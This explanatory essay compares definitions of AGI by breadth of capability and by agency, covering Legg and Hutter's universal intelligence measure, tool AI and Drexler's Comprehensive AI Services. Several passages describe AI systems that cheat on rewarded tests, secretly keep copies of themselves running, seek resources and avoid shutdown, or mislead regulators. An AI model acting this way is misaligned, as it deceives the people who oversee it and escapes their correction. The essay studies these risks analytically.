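# Defining AGI by breadth of capability or by agency

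## What is being defined, and the terms needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it or better. Several companies have announced that they intend to build AGI, and some government strategies already refer to it, but people disagree about what would count. One family of definitions requires only breadth of capability, so a system is AGI once it performs well enough across a wide enough range of tasks, however it came to do so. The other family counts only agents as AGI. An agent is roughly a system that acts in pursuit of goals, and the strictest version of this definition requires the goals to be the system's own.

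Defining AGI by breadth and defining it by agency can classify the same system differently. Suppose a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of human writing to continue text, solves olympiad mathematics problems, answers doctoral-level questions in several sciences and converses well, but does nothing until somebody types a request. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that the best such models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson's summary of the article for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal olympiad performance, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. On this account, frontier models meet the first two tiers, and few humans meet the third.

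Chen and his co-authors concede that these models form no independent goals and start nothing unprompted, but they think this doesn't matter. They argue that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when consulted would still be intelligent. The philosophy site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, carried a reply that accepted this description of the models but found the argument much too hasty. Some experts hold that general intelligence requires agency and autonomy, and if they are right, a language model could never qualify.

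### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "AGI" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in a discussion of military arms races. Gubrud used the term for systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire and reason with knowledge of every kind, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human thinking. These systems need not be conscious or have any competence that their application does not require.

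This is a breadth definition, and what frightened Gubrud about the thing he defined was its obedience. Human soldiers and engineers tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. A fully automated war machine could be "ordered into action without delay or resistance". (When Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quoted his definition for Google DeepMind, the words "industrial or military" dropped out, and it reads a good deal more peaceably without them.)

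The second coinage was independent of the first. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers "2002 or so" and says that someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to him a few years later. Goertzel had decided against "strong AI" partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who built chess programs, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

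Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that researchers adopted the new name, AGI, to return to the field's original goal after successes on single tasks such as chess (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered the name pejorative because it implied that only some of her colleagues were doing meaningful work.

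The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) contains the definition of AGI that people still quote. It defines AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created. The definition therefore included both breadth and self-direction from the start.

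In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel went further and wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. They excluded SOAR, a long-running attempt to model human problem solving in software, as "a disembodied problem-solving tool" because its builders had not given it real autonomy. Yet a few pages later they listed five things an AGI should be able to do: solve problems without restriction to one domain, handle some domains with special efficiency, combine its general and specialised skills, learn from its surroundings and teachers, and improve at new kinds of problem with experience. Self-control is not on the list, so both sides of the present dispute can claim, with some justification, that the book supports their definition.

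Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a program tries to pass for a human in a text conversation, is the older behavioural standard behind these definitions. Pennachin and Goertzel regard passing it as sufficient but not necessary for AGI, since a machine without a body could hardly be expected to talk convincingly about having the flu.

### Approximation, agents and autonomy

Function approximation means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until its outputs match a set of examples. Bennett (2025) describes most of modern machine learning this way in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_. For example, a program that fits a curve to the floor areas and prices of a thousand houses can then estimate the price of a house that wasn't among them.

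Sometimes the examples are behavioural data, meaning records of what people wrote, said or did. A program fitted to the recorded moves of chess masters can propose a plausible move in a position that no master ever met. The masters were trying to win, but the fitting procedure does not have winning as an explicit objective. Whether the program forms anything that deserves to be called a goal by copying them depends on the program, and calling the process "function approximation" does not settle it.

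An agent, in the thin sense that engineers use, takes in observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. A thermostat is an agent in this sense because turning on the heating changes the temperature it measures next. A program that labels holiday photographs is not, because its labels have no effect on which photograph comes next. An agent is goal-directed if it acts to bring about a particular outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it steers round a chair to reach its charging dock. The richer idea of an agent with its "own agenda" goes back to Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), which aimed to define autonomous agents in a way that separates them from programs in general.

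Autonomy is how much a system does without human direction. A set of commentaries by Duch and colleagues treats it as a relation, in which a system is autonomous *from* something. The system may be autonomous from its physical surroundings, in that it does more than respond to each stimulus, or from other agents who could influence or exploit it. The commentary also describes a special case for artificial agents, which is autonomy within delegated work. Autonomy is separate from having aims, since a program that sorts a company's post all night unsupervised has a lot of autonomy but no aims of its own, while a prisoner has aims but very little freedom to act on them.

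Autonomy, the ability to work through a task without a person prompting each step, is different from having an agenda, meaning goals of one's own. Confusing the two makes the agency definition seem less reasonable than it is. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be*, holds that AGI "doesn't need to involve the idea of agency", since the three words indicate only a general level of capability. He also argues well against adding agency as an extra condition. Anyone can write a few lines of code that keep feeding a language model the next step of a task, and Lambert calls it a stupid answer to say that this loop would turn the model into AGI. It is hard to disagree, but the loop adds autonomy, not an agenda. The task still came from a person, so someone who reserves the name AGI for systems with their own goals can consistently say that the looped model is no nearer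 to AGI than before.

### Three grades of goal

It helps to sort goals by how long they last and where they came from.

A user may give a system a goal for a single task, such as booking a table for four on Friday, and the goal ends when the task is done. Most current uses of AI agents are like this. Chen and his co-authors observe that even coding agents typically act only after a user triggers a task, though they may then do much of the work unaided.

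A goal may also persist across tasks. If a company instructs its purchasing system to keep costs down, the instruction applies to today's order for paper and next month's order for lorries. The goal shapes choices that no one specifically discussed with the system, but someone still assigned it and can, in principle, withdraw it.

A system has an agenda of its own if it has a goal that persists across different tasks and that nobody assigned. For example, a system might do bookkeeping, translation and scheduling for different customers, and in all three jobs quietly arrange to keep a copy of itself running, although no instruction from its developer or any user mentions copies.

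Some cases are less clear than these examples. Suppose developers reward a system in training for high test scores, hoping to make it competent, and it ends up pursuing the scores themselves, cheating where it can. The developers caused this goal without meaning to assign it. It seems right to count it as unassigned, because a goal is assigned only if someone chose it and would recognise it as theirs. The goal can still be unassigned even though training caused it, just as human ambitions have causes.

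Definitions that require agency can require different grades of it. A system could have the self-control in Goertzel and Pennachin's definition if it governed its own conduct while pursuing an assigned goal. Bennett takes AGI to be an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist does. He argues that such a system needs autonomy, agency and motives because it has to prioritise, plan experiments and balance exploring against acting on what it knows. This is a serious argument for treating some agency as part of capability, since a system that cannot decide what to try next is less broadly capable. The argument supports requiring goals that persist through a long investigation, but not goals that the system chooses for itself. A human scientist can do excellent work on a problem that a funding agency picked, and an artificial one presumably could too.

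Assigned goals are also enough for instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the argument. A system assigned to prove theorems and one assigned to sell shoes would both get further with more computing time and money, and neither would get anywhere after someone switched it off. A capable planner with either goal therefore has a reason to acquire resources and stay in operation, even if nobody designed it to do so.

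The claim is about what reasons a system has. Whether the system acts on them depends on whether it plans far enough ahead to find them, how long its goal lasts, and what else constrains it. A fortune is of little use to an agent that has ten minutes to book a table, but of more use to one with a standing instruction to maximise shoe sales. The second agent also has a reason to stay switched on, which was never part of its instruction, so its assigned goal starts to become harder to distinguish from an agenda of its own.

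### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about whether some model "is AGI" tend to conflate three questions. The conceptual question is whether broad capability is enough for a model to count as AGI. The empirical question is whether enough breadth leads a model to have goals, particularly persistent goals that nobody assigned. The practical question is which definition is more useful for judging danger.

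The model that waits for requests counts as AGI if breadth suffices, but not if the definition requires an agenda. Choosing between these definitions is a conceptual matter, and it would not settle the empirical question of whether the model's broader successor will acquire an agenda.

An argument about AGI can easily switch definitions midway. For example, someone might argue that AGI by definition has goals of its own, that companies are building AGI, and that companies are therefore building something with goals of its own. The second premise is true only if "AGI" means what the companies mean by it, which may be breadth alone, and in that case the conclusion doesn't follow. It is also a mistake to conclude that a system is nothing to fear because it has no agenda and therefore isn't AGI. A system with no agenda can still be dangerous, as Gubrud's obedient war machine would be.

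Research findings could also affect how AGI is defined. If systems beyond some level of breadth always had an agenda, the two definitions would pick out the same systems at that level, and the dispute over the name would matter much less. There would be a strong case for two names if research showed that breadth and an agenda can easily occur separately. Burnell and colleagues define AGI progress by what a system can do. They treat its propensities, meaning what it *tends* to do, as a separate subject that people deciding whether to deploy it need to study.

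*AGI*, a briefing by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, defines AGI by breadth, as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. It says severe risks are possible because such a system could pursue "arbitrary goals, including malicious goals", and these include goals that a malicious user types in.

### What makes a definition good

The term has no settled meaning. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted in their preface that general intelligence is "not a fully well-defined term", and Lambert observes that no regulator or academic community is in a position to settle its definition. Asking which definition of a vague term is *true* is unproductive. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a better procedure, explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one and judges the replacement by how useful it is. The replacement should be reasonably close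 to existing use, precise, and fruitful, meaning that it lets people state laws or draw conclusions that the old concept did not. Carnap also valued simplicity, but ranked it below the other three criteria.

Temperature is a good example of what he had in mind. It replaced "warm" and "cold" in science, although it does not quite match them. On a winter morning, an iron railing and a wooden bench feel very different but have the same temperature. People accepted the mismatch because far more of physics can be stated in terms of temperature than in terms of what feels cold.

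Closeness to existing use does little to help choose between the two definitions of AGI, since Gubrud's wording favours breadth and the 2007 preface includes both breadth and agency. How fruitful a definition is depends on who is using it. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted one that would guide people building systems. An economist forecasting wages needs to know which jobs a system can do and can mostly ignore where its goals come from. An engineer who must be able to switch the system off also needs to know where those goals come from. Legislators have a different need again, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that a single regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI is "simply impossible".

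The breadth definition is more precise than the agency definition, because tests produce scores, whereas a goal that no one assigned is hard to distinguish from a misinterpreted instruction. This advantage is limited, because someone still has to decide which tasks belong in the test, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, and which humans to compare it with. One alternative to listing tasks is to define general intelligence mathematically, over all possible environments. The 2007 preface singled out work of this kind by Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber as a meaningful formalisation of the field's ultimate goal, but acknowledged that it offered no practical way to build anything.

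## Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence

The best-known definition of this mathematical kind comes from Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for common features in ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. All concerned an individual dealing with an environment. Most implied success, and therefore a goal, and their emphasis on learning implied that the individual doesn't know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

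The sentence refers to both an agent and a wide range of environments, so it could belong to either family of definitions. How much agency it requires depends on the mathematics.

### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The way the coins land is the observation, and the winnings are the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, a good player notices after a few rounds and changes the guess.

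The framework uses rewards because a tester can't always explain the task. A dog, for example, can't understand a verbal explanation, but it can learn what to do if it gets treats for the right behaviour. A tester can set almost any task by choosing what to reward.

An agent's score is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent's policy, a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action, based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. Σ means that these values are weighted and added up, and Υ (upsilon) is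 the resulting score.

An environment's weight depends on K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

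There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave more weight to simpler ones, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

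The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so no computer can run AIXI or compute an exact score for a real system. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing an agent on many randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness proposed a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

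### A toy example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.55 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| B | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.55 |
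| Score | | | 0.5 | about 0.481 |

The specialist wins narrowly because its one skill is in the environment with the most weight. This result may be surprising in a measure of breadth. Legg and Hutter's own example of a specialist, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, does much worse. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so playing it well adds little to the score, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing anywhere else. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, usually repeats the best one, and acts at random a tenth of the time.

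Swapping the complexities of A and C lowers the specialist's score to 0.125 and leaves the generalist's at about 0.481. The ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed.

A different reference machine could cause such a swap. One programming language may have a single command for an operation that takes a page of code in another. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes complexities by a limited number of bits. That hardly matters for the complexity of a trillion-bit string, but it matters a great deal in a sum where each additional bit halves an environment's weight and the shortest programs contribute most.

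Legg and Hutter wrote that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

### How bad the dependence can get

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be enormous. They constructed reference machines that mislead AIXI. One construction starts with any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. It adds an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to that policy, but never gives a reward again after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. They choose the machine so that this environment has a very short program, and therefore a very large weight.

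Suppose the resulting odds in favour of hell are a hundred to one. Departing from the policy is then worth at most about 0.0099, because there is only a 1 in 101 chance of any further reward and the reward can't exceed 1. If AIXI expects more than 0.01 from following the policy, it follows it. It never discovers its mistake, because an agent that never departs from the policy sees the same things whether or not the threat is real. When the task is to predict a sequence of bits, a machine of this kind could keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

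An AIXI built on such a machine can score close to the minimum when a different machine supplies the weights. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum with the right choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but ruling them out on that ground would take a satisfactory account of what a natural machine is, and nobody has one. One could require that short programs be enough to translate to and from some standard machine, but this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine, as Leike's later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats. The length limit may not even exclude the bad cases, because Leike and Hutter's bounds on the translation programs grow with the complexity of the favoured policy, and doing nothing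 is a very simple policy.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does better than another in every computable environment. For any two policies that behave differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second. An agent that did better in every environment would score higher on every machine, so this result rules out one way to rank agents regardless of the choice of machine.

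Pure prediction is much less vulnerable to a bad choice of machine. A program that predicts a sequence sees the right answer after every guess, so a bad choice causes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent that avoids an action never sees what that action would have led to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good exploration method to AIXI can alleviate the problem. Exploration improves the agent, but the score still depends on the machine as much as before. Exploration can also require an agent to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, as is the case for one agent that Leike and Hutter discuss.

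The formula still leaves open which tasks belong in the test, because whoever picks the reference machine decides which environments count most. But it makes this choice explicit, unlike most lists of tasks.

### How much agency the score requires

An agent must produce actions to get a score, but the measure sets almost no other conditions. Legg and Hutter allow the agent π to be an algorithm that prints the digits of a number, or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. A language model that does nothing until somebody types a request also fits the framework, because the environment always moves first. The request is an observation and the reply is an action. However, the model would lose reward in any environment where it needed to take the initiative and did not.

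In their informal definition, Legg and Hutter say that intelligence comes into effect when an agent has an objective that it "actively pursues". In their formula, however, the environment supplies the rewards, and V measures how much reward the agent receives, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it as a goal. Even an agent that acts at random gets a score, though usually a poor one.

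The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its answers in a gigantic table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how a system works inside if it succeeds in a huge range of environments. Leike and Hutter's version of the measure strengthens Block's objection, because later rewards count for less and less. One could store AIXI's first few million moves in a table and choose any action after that. AIXI calculates which action will bring the most reward, but a long enough table could score as close to AIXI as anyone liked without calculating anything.

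AIXI has a goal that persists for as long as it runs, but Hutter assigned that goal when he wrote the equation, so AIXI has no agenda of its own. Legg and Hutter considered whether rewards should be part of the agent, since human pain and pleasure are internal. They saw that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compared to taking drugs. They thought a separate goal system, outside both agent and environment, would be more accurate, but they left the rewards in the environment for simplicity.

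Legg and Hutter's definition is therefore about agents only in the minimal engineering sense of the word, and it measures breadth. It sets no score above which a system counts as AGI. Pedro Ortega has proposed a counterpart based on imitation instead of reward.

### Wang's alternative

Pei Wang thinks the way a system works should matter. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must be finite, so it has to manage its memory and processing power. It must work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value as they are delayed. It must also be open to tasks its designers never anticipated, including ones that conflict with what it has learned.

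Wang defines adaptation as the attempt to use past experience to deal with the future, whether or not it succeeds. A sensible adjustment still counts as adaptive even if it makes things worse because the world changes abruptly. Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be "having a constant and invariant ability", as with an animal's instinct or an ordinary computer program. The giant table does not count as intelligent by this definition, however much reward it collects, because it never learns.

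Legg and Hutter had considered an earlier version of this definition and called resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that the limits need no mention if every possible system has them, and that if some new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

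Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, explicit or not, and that people don't usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. This is a fair description of ordinary usage, and it counts against AIXI, which does little else. The rat is a good reply to anyone who would divide ability by brain size. Wang's claim is different, since he holds that coping with scarcity is what intelligence consists of. (François Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills, is also about more than the final level of performance.)

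Wang's other objection is weaker. He says that in Legg and Hutter's framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. But only the rule that generates observations and rewards is fixed. Each new observation can depend on everything the agent has done, so an agent could destroy a bridge and later find it gone.

Wang's definition has its own difficulty with success, since it is hard to see why anyone would call a system highly intelligent if it kept adapting but almost never got anything right. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts.

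Wang comes closer than Legg and Hutter to requiring goals inside the system. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he writes of a system's ability "to achieve its goals", and his reasoning program, NARS, stores goals in memory alongside beliefs and can revise them with experience. But a system that is open to new tasks can take its goals from other people, so his definition, like theirs, does not require the system to have its own agenda. His definition could still exclude a broadly capable language model whose parameters stay fixed after training, if adaptation requires the model to keep what it learns and not just adjust to new information within a conversation.

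## Tool AI and AI services as general capability without one agent

Legg and Hutter's measure and Wang's definition both assess a single system. Two proposals for building AI describe general capability without a unified agent, meaning one system whose parts serve a single consistent set of goals. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky suggested that a general AI could work out what to do and leave people to carry it out. In 2019, Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of limited systems could together have general capability. If either is right, something could meet a breadth definition of AGI without being a unified agent.

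### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute for assuming that AGI would be an agent maximising some quantity. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then follow the route, change the settings or ignore it.

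Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with the same first instruction, which is to calculate the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A. A tool shows the user A, its likely consequences and some alternatives. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can replace "carry out A" with "display A", and Karnofsky believed that this was possible with nearly all modern software. He called it a category error to describe such a tool as wanting something, and saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. (The "oracle" of earlier discussions was usually an agent that people kept locked in a box and questioned. Yoshua Bengio's later proposal for a non-agentic Scientist AI is closer to Karnofsky's tool.)

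Karnofsky answered several objections to tool AI. He argued that a tool that needs more data can display a proposal to collect it. If developers use a tool to improve its own code, they can stop after a set number of rounds and have a better tool. If someone racing for power releases an agent anyway, that person is unlikely to have waited for a theory of safe goals, so the remedy is security against reckless people.

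Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that tool AI is simple to describe in English but hard to program. No program can check every possible plan, so it has to search selectively, and the plan it finds depends on how it searches. He pointed out that anyone can count the moves in a proposed Rubik's Cube solution, but computer scientists needed about thirty years to produce a program that solves any position in at most twenty moves. A planner that outdid human researchers on such problems would have to do original research and write new programs. It would already have most of what makes an agent powerful, even if it only printed its plans instead of acting on them.

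Displaying the plan is also difficult. If the planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the full explanation may be a calculation that no human can follow, so the program needs a rule for choosing a summary. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how such a rule could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program prints that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

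This example works against a program that scores its *answers* by what happens after somebody reads them, whereas Karnofsky's tool scores actions and then reports the scores. Drexler (2019) makes the same distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence*, where an adviser can rank options by what would follow if the client adopted each one, without giving any weight to which one the client adopts. This distinction answers the suicide case fairly well, but it doesn't supply the rule for choosing a summary. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

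The post *Tools want to become agents* also warns that the best plan a tool finds may be to run the tool itself as an agent, since a good plan uses the user's resources and the tool is one of them. The user can refuse, but only by accepting a plan the tool rates as worse.

### Why tools might lose to agents

Even if tool AIs are possible, people may not keep using them. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools both economically and intellectually.

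The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which implies that if people take up a fraction h of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay in each decision can at best double its speed by improving its software, and can go faster than that only by removing the staff.

Keeping people involved may not prevent mistakes. In advanced chess, where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, more and more wins came from exploiting human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People also usually want the result rather than advice. A driver uses Google Maps to get somewhere, so a car that drives itself there is better.

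Branwen's argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster when it can choose its own data. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 at which labels change from "no" to "yes". With randomly placed examples, it needs roughly a thousand to locate the point to within a thousandth. If it can choose which example to have labelled, it can halve the remaining interval each time, so ten are enough. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which exposed it to positions that were not in the human games.

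Branwen also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, since an agent can always choose to just answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas companies have to choose between systems they know how to build and can safely deploy.

The learning argument is stronger. It gives good reason to expect capable systems to make many choices, but much less reason to expect them to have agendas of their own. Branwen counts it as an action when a program concentrates on one part of an image, spends longer on a hard question or picks its next training example. These actions require agency only in the thin engineering sense. A program that labels photographs becomes an agent in that sense once it chooses which photograph to study next, but it still has no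 aim beyond labelling photographs.

The work can also be split between a large model, which is trained on fixed data and does most of the reasoning, and a small program around it, which turns the model's outputs into actions.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, accepted that people would want AI systems that act in the world, and that some of these would be agents. But he denied that general capability had to take the form of an agent, and called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

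Drexler begins with bounded services, which perform a limited task with limited resources. His main example is translation, where the job ends once the system has returned the translated text. An excellent translation system might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology. But training it for quality and low cost would direct all of this knowledge at the current text, because any computing time spent on next year's translations would be wasted.

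Services can be combined. In a self-driving car, for example, one component provides perception to the rest of the car and another provides planning. Some services only coordinate others.

Building a service is also a collection of tasks. Someone has to interpret the client's request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, test it, watch how it performs in use and upgrade it. A service can do each of these tasks, so services can be used to build other services.

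If AI can gradually automate and speed up every human task, it can do the same for the tasks that make up AI research and development, so better tools help to produce better tools. In Drexler's version, this feedback doesn't require a machine that rewrites itself, which is how people usually imagine it. He writes that "agents are products, not development tools." Some systems produce algorithms, others use the algorithms to build products, and the products needn't contain any machinery for learning or development.

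General capability is then a property of the whole collection. Drexler's slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, summarize the idea: "The “C” in CAIS does the work of “G” in AGI". No single service can do everything, but the collection can produce a new service whenever somebody needs one.

A translation system that no longer learns isn't intelligent by Wang's definition, but the collection of services that builds and upgrades such systems does adapt to new tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure can also be applied to the whole collection by treating it as the policy π.

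CAIS is partly a description of how the industry already worked and partly a recommendation. Drexler warned that comprehensive services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build.

### Designing a drug

Drexler applies the idea to a familiar worry, which he quotes from Nate Soares, that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler finds it hard to imagine developers treating cancer research as a single task for a single system, because it involves so many different kinds of work.

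Suppose a company wants a drug for one type of lung cancer. A literature service ranks the proteins a drug might block, and a chemist picks one. A design service generates ten thousand molecules that might fit it. Another service predicts which would damage the liver, and the company's laboratory makes and tests the best twenty. A planning service then drafts a clinical trial, and an ethics committee and a regulator decide whether it may go ahead.

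None of these services needs a goal that lasts beyond its task. The toxicity service succeeds if its predictions match the laboratory's measurements, even if the company later cancels the project.

Drug development requires a long-term goal where someone decides, over perhaps ten years, which protein to pursue, when to give up on a molecule and how to spend the remaining budget. Drexler would leave these decisions to people, while AI systems would suggest options, describe their human consequences and point out likely objections. But the company could also give the whole job to a program, instructing it to get a drug approved and authorizing it to hire laboratories and direct the other services. The program would then be an agent with an assigned goal that persists across tasks, and by instrumental convergence it would have a reason to protect its budget and stay switched on.

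A long-term aim can also enter less visibly, through the choice between versions of a service. If the company keeps whichever version of the planning service wins the most approvals, it may eventually select one whose drafts reassure regulators, whether or not the trials would reveal that a drug is useless. Each job is still short, but the company selects versions by the same aim for years. Drexler thinks selection will mostly favour sticking to the task, because anything else costs money. But here the company measures success at the task by approvals, so sticking to the task means reassuring the regulator.

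### Objections to CAIS

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several months of conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he suspected that powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak services would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

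Ngo argued that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he couldn't see how to split that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. Drexler's report has a general answer to this. Engineers already divide design work into stages, and a single opaque system that designed aircraft would have to carry out the same stages internally. As Drexler put it, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." That is true, but it doesn't conflict with Ngo's view, which was that people couldn't specify the parts of a capable system, or even understand them, as well as training could discover them. He was right about this. Language models learned to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions within one network, without anyone designing a module for each task.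 Drexler later acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems, and that language models significantly weakened his argument, though not decisively. He now stresses that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role.

Even if services stay separate, they might together behave like one agent. Drexler replies that a system of rational agents need not maximise any single utility function, meaning a score that ranks all outcomes consistently. The voting paradox shows why. Suppose three services vote on plans X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each service's preferences are consistent, but no utility function can represent the group's preferences, because X would have to score higher than itself.

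This proves only that a collection need not act as one agent, not that it won't. Ngo identified the service that coordinates the others as a possible source of trouble. To combine services for new and complex tasks, it would need broad knowledge, excellent planning and permission to work for a very long time. If it had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services as well, which again raises the question of whether such a division can compete. Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in collections as a subject for further study.

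Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, shareholders may replace the executive with the AI and give it a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. But Drexler argues in his report that leaders will have little reason to let it happen. He expects AI to take over tactical decisions where speed matters, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. Strategic decisions are slower, and a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options to leaders instead.

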